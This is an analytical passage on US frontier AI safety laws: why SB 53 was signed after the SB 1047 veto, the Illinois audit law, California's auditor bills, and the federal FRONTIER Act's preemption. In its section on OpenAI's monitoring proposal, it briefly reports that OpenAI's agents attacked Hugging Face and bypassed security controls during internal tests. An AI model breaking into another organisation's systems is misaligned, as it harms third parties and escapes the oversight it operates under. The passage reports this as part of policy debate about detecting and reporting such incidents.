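A company that has signed the Code could argue that the state laws add little except paperwork. The Code already requires it to write a framework, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents, often to a higher standard than the state laws do. CSIS finds that safety frameworks, risk assessment, mitigation and some form of publication appear in all the American and international schemes it compares.

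CSIS attributes this similarity to overlapping groups of experts, companies and advocacy organisations rather than to Europe exporting its rules. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the groups behind the Code's safety chapter, later contributed to the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53. In it, she and her colleagues describe SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The Code gives companies less freedom to choose their practices but lets them keep more of the evidence confidential.

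A company that has signed the EU code and tested its model under it before release will already have most of the material for its state reports. The state laws differ more from the code in what the public learns and in what happens when a company breaks a promise. The code's safety chapter has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks, while both states can fine a large developer for doing so. The states can also penalise a company simply for breaking a commitment it made, whereas the Commission would probably have to show that the failure also breached the AI Act.

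The state laws also go beyond the Code by requiring quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The Code's commitments cover development and internal use, but a Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. A laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without having to send the AI Office a report on it.

The argument that the state laws repeat the Code is weakest for companies that haven't signed it. Meta, for example, hasn't signed, so it can show the Commission that it complies with EU law by other means, without committing to publish a summary of its framework. But if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, both states require it to publish a framework and follow it.

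## Why were these bills signed when SB 1047 was vetoed?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. During that year, the proposed rules became milder, an expert group reported to Newsom, some of the largest AI companies stopped publicly opposing Wiener, and Congress debated whether to block state AI laws. Any of these changes could help explain why Newsom signed SB 53. His stated reasons for the veto only partly explain the different outcome, because SB 53 shares most of the faults he found in SB 1047.

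### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener on a good deal. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before it acted, that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He criticised how the bill selected models and what evidence lay behind it:

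1. It selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The public could get a false sense of security.
2. It ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model doing the most basic tasks would have faced the same strict standards.
3. It didn't rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.
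4. It might not keep pace with the technology.

SB 53 doesn't resolve the objection about size. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold, so neither bill would cover a small model that was unusually good at designing pathogens. SB 53's revenue test also exempts more small developers from the full duties.

The trade associations California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued in a joint letter to lawmakers in September 2025 that small companies can build risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They noted that they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Newsom had used a similar argument to justify vetoing that bill, but he signed SB 53.

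Like SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't distinguish between uses of a model. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk settings, or AI that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Under SB 53, a company has the same duties whether its frontier model drafts marketing emails or helps to run a hospital. Those duties are lighter than SB 1047's, so his complaint about strict standards for basic tasks has less force against SB 53.

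SB 53 is arguably worse at keeping pace with AI than the bill Newsom vetoed, because a state agency could have updated SB 1047's compute threshold, but only the Legislature can change SB 53's.

That leaves the demand for empirical grounds, which Newsom met by commissioning a report.

In a press release on the California State Senate's website, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be right, since a rule can burden harmless uses of large models and also miss dangerous small ones. But SB 53 does not cover more models or sort them by use, and a bill would have needed to do both to fix the two problems.

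The parts of SB 1047 that disappeared or shrank most were the release ban, the audits and the size of the fines. Newsom's veto message didn't single these out, though he may have had them in mind when he wrote of "stringent standards". Someone who had read only that message would not have predicted SB 53.

### The working group's report

On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office (2024) announced that outside experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar would help develop guardrails for generative AI.

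Li, a Stanford academic, wasn't a neutral choice. Fortune described her as a vocal opponent of SB 1047 who had argued in the magazine that the bill would harm American innovation. Her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, and The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that lobbied against SB 1047.

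The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is more sceptical of them. The report took no position on any bill.

The group used the oil industry to show why outsiders should be able to check what companies disclose. ExxonMobil researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately from the 1970s onwards, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The group thought independent risk assessment could have given officials the evidence earlier.

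The report also supplied some of the evidence that Newsom had found missing. It said that models had improved rapidly since the veto, and that evidence they could help novices with biological and other weapons had grown even between the report's draft and final versions. It cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. If Newsom was undecided in 2024, he therefore had somewhat better grounds for acting in 2025, whatever the bill contained.

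SB 53 follows the group's advice unevenly:

| What the group advised or suggested | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, security practices and tests before release | Requires all three in some form |
| Disclose how developers obtain training data and how people use the models | Leaves this out |
| Have independent parties verify safety claims | Requires companies only to disclose how far third parties were involved |
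| Protect outside researchers who test models for risks | Leaves this out |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers as well as illegal acts | Does so for employees in certain safety roles |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Does so |
| Start with a narrow set of reportable harms, and consider letting agencies widen it | Starts narrow, but Cal OES can't widen it |
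| Avoid using compute alone, and be cautious about tests based on company size | Combines compute with company revenue |
| Provide a way to update thresholds or replace them | Requires yearly advice to the Legislature |

SB 53's lack of verification is its most serious departure from the group's advice. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the audits in an earlier version of the bill matched that advice.

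The group's advice gives more support to other parts of the law, including the narrow definition of an incident. The group also accepted that a revenue test can make sense if lawmakers want to shield start-ups, but worried that it would miss small companies with powerful models.

### How SB 53 became narrower

SB 53 began as a smaller bill, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025, about three weeks after the group's final report, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was adding requirements for safety plans and incident reports. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he called the bill "a work in progress" and promised to refine it with everyone concerned.

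Most of the refinements made it weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the expanded bill that summer, and by the time it met again on 11 September, lawmakers had narrowed the text "to address opposition concerns". Its list includes these changes:

| Version the committee approved in summer 2025 | Version Newsom signed |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
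| $100 million revenue threshold for large developers | $500 million |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Attorney General could redefine which developers the law covers | Department of Technology can only advise |
| Some reportable incidents didn't require actual harm | Most require actual harm |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
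| Whistleblower protection included contractors | Employees in safety roles only |
| No good-faith exception for misleading statements | Good-faith exception |
| Cities and counties could regulate frontier models | State law overrides new local rules |

Some of these changes also made the bill clearer. For example, lawmakers merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, so companies had one standard to interpret instead of two. But within about two months, lawmakers gave up the audits, the higher fines and the Attorney General's power, all of which would have made the law harder to evade.

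In their September letter, the three trade associations thanked Wiener for the concessions but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted developers to have no responsibility for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified, and they objected to having to explain redactions and file quarterly reports on internal use. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had been published only late the previous week.

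### Votes and company positions

Lawmakers supported all three bills by wide margins in the votes below, most of which came before the final texts:

| Bill | Vote | What lawmakers were voting on |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 32–1 in the California Senate, May 2024 | A version from before the August amendments |
| SB 53 | 37–0 in the California Senate, 2025 | The smaller bill, before Wiener added safety plans |
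| SB 53 | 10–0 in the Assembly privacy committee, summer 2025 | The stricter version, with audits |
| RAISE Act | 58–1 and 119–22 in New York's two chambers, June 2025 | The version with a release ban |

The figure for SB 1047 comes from the advocacy site California Compute, and those for SB 53 come from the Assembly committee's analysis. The committee's 10–0 vote is more informative than the Senate's 37–0 vote because it shows that these members were willing to accept audits and fines of up to $10 million. The Senate vote is little evidence of support for the final law.

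The companies' public positions changed much more than the lawmakers' did:

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support in August | Support in September |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against it | No public opposition; cautious welcome on signing |
| Meta | Lobbied against it | No public opposition; "a positive step" after signing |
| Google | Lobbied against it | Not on the committee's list of supporters or opponents |
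| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet | Objected | Opposed unless amended, September |

Anthropic's position changed the least. In a statement quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), it said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but that parts of the bill were "concerning or ambiguous". A year later it endorsed SB 53 without reservations about particular clauses, though it said no major law is perfect and that it would still prefer federal rules.

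OpenAI and Meta didn't publicly oppose SB 53, and Wiener had appealed directly to the major AI companies, according to the press report *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). On the day Newsom signed the bill, an OpenAI spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it could help harmonise state and federal rules "if implemented correctly".

Companies that stayed publicly silent on SB 53 did not necessarily accept it. Google and Meta belong to the trade association CCIA, which could argue against the bill for them without either company opposing it publicly. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes a last-minute industry campaign against SB 53 that cost millions of dollars. The New Republic reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, for all his documents about SB 53.

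Some politicians also softened their opposition. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom in 2024 asking him to veto SB 1047, and Tech Policy Press reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, shared the industry's concerns. One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, called SB 53 "less than perfect" in an interview reprinted by Stocktonia, but said many people in the industry thought it much better than New York's bill. Newsom could therefore sign SB 53 with less risk of a public fight within his party.

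### Did the milder contents decide it?

Newsom's decisions in autumn 2025 are consistent with the bills' contents having decided the outcome. He signed SB 53, which left out SB 1047's most demanding duties. Miller (2025), in *Calif. governor signals balancing act for AI regulation by nixing broad proposals*, reported that he also signed rules for companion chatbots but rejected more sweeping AI restrictions, citing overlap and overreach.

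One of the bills Newsom rejected would have made companion chatbots safer for children. Wong (2025) wrote in *State Yields on AI Laws* that the industry had fought it, and that technology companies had warned politicians they would leave California if the state regulated AI too strictly. Activists told her the threat had worked. They had an interest in saying so, but Newsom's statements show how much he values the industry. He wrote in his SB 1047 veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, and his office repeated the figure when it announced SB 53.

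Newsom described the industry's influence differently. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," he said on 24 September 2025 of a bill he didn't name, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). The trade associations didn't get everything they wanted and continued to oppose SB 53, which supports his claim not to have submitted to industry. But the bill no longer included the duties that would have interfered most with how companies build and release models.

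The best-supported explanation is that the later bills were milder. This fits Newsom's veto of SB 1047, his signing of SB 53, and his treatment of other AI bills. The main weakness of this explanation is that he never publicly attributed the veto to SB 1047's release ban or audits.

### Did the experts give Newsom cover?

A respected report could help a governor defend his decision, because he could tell companies that the law followed the science and tell safety advocates that he had kept his promise to return to the subject. Newsom did use the report publicly, as one would expect if this mattered. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) calls the law "responsive to the recommendations" and includes a statement from the group's three leaders. Li's support was especially useful because she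 had been one of SB 1047's best-known academic critics and was now speaking well of its successor.

The leaders were more restrained than the governor's office. They wrote that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report. That is a fair description, because the law adopts the disclosure they recommended but leaves out most of the verification. These omissions mattered less to Newsom than having the leaders' approval.

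Newsom commissioned the report on the day of the veto, when he was already promising to work with lawmakers on a different approach, so it wasn't an independent cause. It may have changed his mind, or it may have given him a respectable way to sign the kind of bill he already wanted. His public statements fit either possibility.

### Did SB 53 only require what companies already did?

A law that writes existing practice into statute requires companies to change little, so they have less reason to oppose it. Wiener said in July 2025 that SB 53 would codify voluntary commitments by the leading developers. Anthropic likewise said in its letter of support that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. The company also argued that without a law, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, putting those that kept them at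 a commercial disadvantage.

Existing industry practice is a better explanation for which duties survived in SB 53 than for why Newsom changed his decision. The bill kept published safety plans and system cards but dropped yearly outside audits, which weren't standard practice. But the major companies had made their voluntary commitments before the 2024 veto, and Wiener mentioned them in his response to it. If matching existing practice had been enough for Newsom, he could have asked for a bill limited to those commitments a year earlier.

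It also exaggerates how much companies were disclosing. The expert group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard on which major developers averaged 47 per cent for disclosing information about risks and 31 per cent for disclosing measures to reduce them. The requirement to file confidential summaries with a state agency and the fines for breaking a published plan were also new.

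### Did Washington make a state law more valuable?

Newsom's office justified SB 53 partly by citing the "failure of the federal government" to pass a comprehensive AI policy, and offered the law as a model for the nation. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom encouraged lawmakers to align the act with any future federal standard while keeping its "high bar".

Federal inaction alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. Congress hadn't regulated frontier models in 2024 either, and Newsom said in his veto message that such inaction could justify a state law. But the situation in Washington changed in two ways between the two decisions. In 2024 President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and Newsom could point to guidance that a federal safety institute was preparing. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Republicans in Congress then tried to stop states from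 regulating AI at all, until the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1 in July.

The attempt could have made Newsom either more or less likely to sign. A state law is less useful if Congress may soon override it. But it can also be a model for the federal rule, and a governor can present it as resistance to an unpopular president. Will Rinehart, a policy analyst quoted by Stocktonia, thought a law with support from AI laboratories could help Newsom if he ran for president, because it would let him appear both pro-growth and responsive to voters' concerns.

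Events in Washington are therefore a plausible reason for signing *some* law in 2025, but they don't explain why the law had to be weaker than SB 1047. If the gap in federal regulation was growing, that was, if anything, a reason to sign a stronger law.

### New York as a second case

In 2025, New York's legislature sent Governor Hochul a strict bill that included a release ban. Congress had still not acted and companies were already publishing safety plans, but Hochul signed the bill only after legislative leaders agreed to replace its text with one based on SB 53. Federal inaction and existing company practice were therefore not enough to get her to accept the strict bill unchanged.

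Hochul's decision fits the explanation that these bills were signed because they were milder than SB 1047. It gives less support to the explanation that expert findings provided political cover, because she started from California's statute rather than the findings of a panel she had appointed. California's report could still have influenced her indirectly, since it had shaped that statute.

Existing practice probably mattered more in New York than in California. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, large developers had less than two weeks before they had to comply with SB 53. A New York law with nearly the same duties would add little to their costs, while the June version would have required them to meet a second, stricter standard. The Trump administration's complaints about a patchwork of state laws gave Hochul another reason to match California, although they could equally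 have persuaded her not to sign the bill.

In both states, the legislature was willing to go further than the governor. California's passed SB 1047, and New York's passed the original RAISE Act with majorities large enough, in principle, to override a veto. But legislators who supported a bill might not have voted to override a veto of it, and neither legislature forced its stricter text into lasting law. Newsom also influenced the drafting of SB 53. Wiener worked with Newsom's office on the bill, so the concessions of September 2025 may partly reflect what lawmakers expected Newsom to accept.

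Two cases aren't enough to separate the four explanations. In California, the bill's contents, the report, the companies' positions and federal politics all changed between the veto and the signing. New York isn't an independent test, because the final RAISE Act copied California's law. Neither Newsom nor Hochul had to decide on a strict bill that an expert panel had endorsed, or on a mild one that the major AI companies still opposed. Either decision would have been a clearer test.

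## Are other states and Washington adopting the same model or a stronger one?

Illinois copied most of SB 53 in July 2026 and added the yearly independent audits that California's lawmakers had dropped. California then passed rules for AI auditors, but it still doesn't require developers to hire one. The leading bill in Congress would go further than California, New York or Illinois and let a federal official halt a dangerous model. It hadn't passed by December 2026, and its two main sponsors hadn't agreed on how much state law it should displace.

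### What Illinois copied and what it changed

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. A company's framework has to describe how it "approaches" the same ten subjects. The act also repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident, so the attack on Hugging Face would be as hard to classify in Illinois as in California.

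Illinois took most of its procedures from New York. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one occurred, not within the 15 days that CSIS lists for Illinois. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs, as in New York, but they renew the statement every year instead of every two years. The maximum fines are also the same, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also copied a drafting error from New York by setting a daily fine for operating a "large frontier model", a term neither act defines. It didn't copy DIGIT's power to add reporting requirements by regulation.

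Illinois's text improves on California's in two ways. Large developers have to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes it easier to compare reports from many companies. Covered employees can report a danger to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which receives the incident reports. SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't protect reports to Cal OES, the equivalent agency in California.

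Under the Illinois law, the registration and whistleblower protection duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The later date will change little for frameworks, since any company large enough to be covered by Illinois's rules already has to publish one in California. It does postpone the audits, which are the main requirement Illinois adds.

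### How the Illinois audit works

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Section 10 also requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check that too.

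The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act doesn't name any.

The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The resulting report must:

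- state whether the company substantially complied;
- describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements;
- assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to enforce the rules;
- explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest;
- carry the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the state Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act still allows redactions. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General an unredacted copy on request. Illinois exempted unredacted audit reports that officials hold from its public records law, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some. But the act gives officials no clear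 right to demand an unredacted report.

A company might promise that an outside laboratory will test every model that reaches the company's highest cyber level, then skip the test for one of three such models. An auditor with access to internal records could find the omission, and the published report would include it unless the company could justify redacting it. The Attorney General could then seek a fine of up to $1 million. If the company's framework required the test only "where practicable", the auditor might conclude that the company had complied.

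The audits address half of the complaint about SB 53, because auditors verify that a company follows its plan. Outsiders such as the Midas Project can check this only by comparing published documents. But the auditors don't judge whether the plan is good enough or the model is safe. The audits also don't cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section of the act, although the auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures for finding incidents.

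The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or after. So far, Illinois has shown that a legislature and governor will enact an audit requirement, but not that the requirement works. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024, has praised the Illinois law. Nine days after Pritzker signed SB 315, the company's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the laws of Illinois, California and New York help move the country towards "a common baseline" (Lehane, 2026).

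### California regulates auditors but not audits

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for IVOs. It must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and write procedures for removing IVOs that mislead it or have conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, an IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year on its methods and relevant changes to its funding.

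The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system. It does give companies one incentive to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a company that passed could use the result to argue that it had been careful.

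The July version of the bill was more ambitious. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have created a new commission to publish both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. In the final version, an existing agency sets criteria for auditors, and working groups advise on standards.

AB 1405 is compulsory, but it applies to auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and give the client a signed report, and members of the public can report misconduct. The legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that lawmakers loosened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version banned this for 12 months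 after an audit, but the final digest mentions a ban only during the audit.

The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, claims that SB 813 codifies a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel. That is generous, because the panel called independent verification necessary, while the release calls the new framework "voluntary". MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that the two bills set "first-in-the-nation standards". California was the first state to provide for state-designated auditors, but Illinois was the first to require an audit.

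The two states' laws could still complement each other. Illinois requires audits but lets companies choose the auditor, and California will have a way to identify qualified auditors. But California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's requirement begins, so companies may have to hire their first auditors under the Illinois law before California has designated any.

### OpenAI's proposal to monitor models in training

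On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a LinkedIn post, it called for developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it described as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

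A monitoring duty would fix a weakness in SB 53, which doesn't specify how hard a company has to look for incidents. Every covered developer would have to look for them, including during internal tests like those in which this summer's breaches happened. But unless lawmakers also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect its model breaking into another organisation and still have no duty to tell Cal OES.

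Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, said OpenAI had a commercial interest in the change. He said monitoring would mean more specialist staff, technology and internal reviews, and that those costs could become a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI acknowledged that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom in a public letter that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't.

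Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. Any moat would depend on which companies had the duty. If it applied only to large frontier developers, start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. OpenAI's main rivals would have to pay for monitoring, but most of them could afford it.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now leads a verification institute, objected to the industry's inconsistency. He pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier, The Next Web reports.

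The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. According to The Next Web, Politico reported that it wasn't clear the changes could pass in time, and neither Newsom's office nor Senator Wiener's spokesperson answered Politico's questions. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed less than three weeks later, don't include the monitoring duty. OpenAI says it has expanded monitoring in its own training and evaluations, but no state law requires its competitors to do the same.

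The lawmakers behind the state laws went further in September. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, announced a letter in which Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading companies to negotiate an agreement. The companies would pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, and outsiders would verify that they all comply. The lawmakers had to ask for a voluntary agreement because none of their three laws lets a state slow a developer down.

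### Utah's failed bill and Colorado's retreat

Utah's legislature considered a similar law in early 2026 but didn't pass it. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, used the 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in revenue. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably use.

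On 12 February, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a letter calling the bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting senator by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, and he plans to bring the bill back in the next session.

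Utah's bill failed even though it would have required roughly what SB 53 does. A bill with moderate requirements might therefore still not pass, particularly in a state where a Republican administration had influence over a Republican legislature.

Michigan lawmakers proposed a frontier AI bill that would require audits, and Massachusetts lawmakers proposed one with a 15-day reporting deadline. Neither bill appears to have become law by November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues named only New York and Illinois as states with frameworks inspired by SB 53.

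Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, rather than frontier models. In May 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department sued but before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder one based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

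### Federal pressure without a federal law

The Justice Department's part in the Colorado case followed an executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to any state whose AI laws count as "onerous".

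An executive order can direct federal lawyers and attach conditions to some funds, but it can't repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the suits over Colorado's act but mentions none against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In its account, no federal challenge, including any by the task force, had led a court to rule a state AI law invalid by the end of November.

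In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory would be harder to apply to SB 53, because Congress hasn't passed a regulatory scheme for frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with.

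The White House also asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but its attitude to the risks later changed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and the model's unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 1 June the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security.

### What Congress might put in place of the state laws

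Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. Its most disputed provision, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would preempt state laws for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the wording could displace all three state frontier laws.

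Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considered it harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. On 16 June, a bipartisan group of 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. The group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

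The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists two Republicans and two Democrats as additional sponsors. The table compares the bill's duties, as summarised in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), with those of the states:

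| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years |
| Standard for the framework | Ten subjects, with the substance left to the company | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California | Minimum requirements set by federal regulation |
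| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | From 2028 | Yes |
| Outside judgement of whether risks are acceptable | No | No | No | Yes, for the very largest developers |
| Power to halt a model | No | No | No | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order |

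The federal bill would replace the state rules with stronger ones on most points. Its spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that fall below the states' revenue threshold. For example, a laboratory with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion developing AI would have to publish a framework and undergo audits. A company that went 30 days without publishing its framework could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

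A licensed verifier would continuously assess whether safeguards were adequate at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

All three states let a company release a model that gives expert help with making a pathogen, as long as the company's own framework allows it and the company reports the results honestly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the release for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full one. Violating such an order could cost the company $10 million a day. The act would revive the power to stop releases that SB 1047 would have given to the courts, but a member of the president's cabinet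 would have to be willing to use it.

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would cancel duties already in force. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so California's Attorney General could probably still bring suits like his November case against OpenAI, which relies on consumer protection and nuisance law. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also survive, since they fall outside the three areas.

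The bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks. If preemption took effect before those requirements did, companies could spend months subject to neither the state duties nor a complete federal replacement.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum standard. States could keep or pass more protective laws, but the federal rules would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan hadn't released the full text.

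If the federal bill set a floor, courts would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual duties. SB 53 does not require audits, so as a whole it is weaker than the federal bill and might be preempted. But its quarterly summaries of internal-use risk could be more protective than the federal equivalent, so that requirement might survive if courts compared individual duties.

### State rules that accept a federal equivalent

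To avoid duplicate reporting, SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, in which case violating that standard also violates SB 53.

This differs from preemption because the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough. It could also strengthen some federal rules. A guidance document normally carries no penalty, but a company that chose to follow one under SB 53 could face a state fine for not complying with it.

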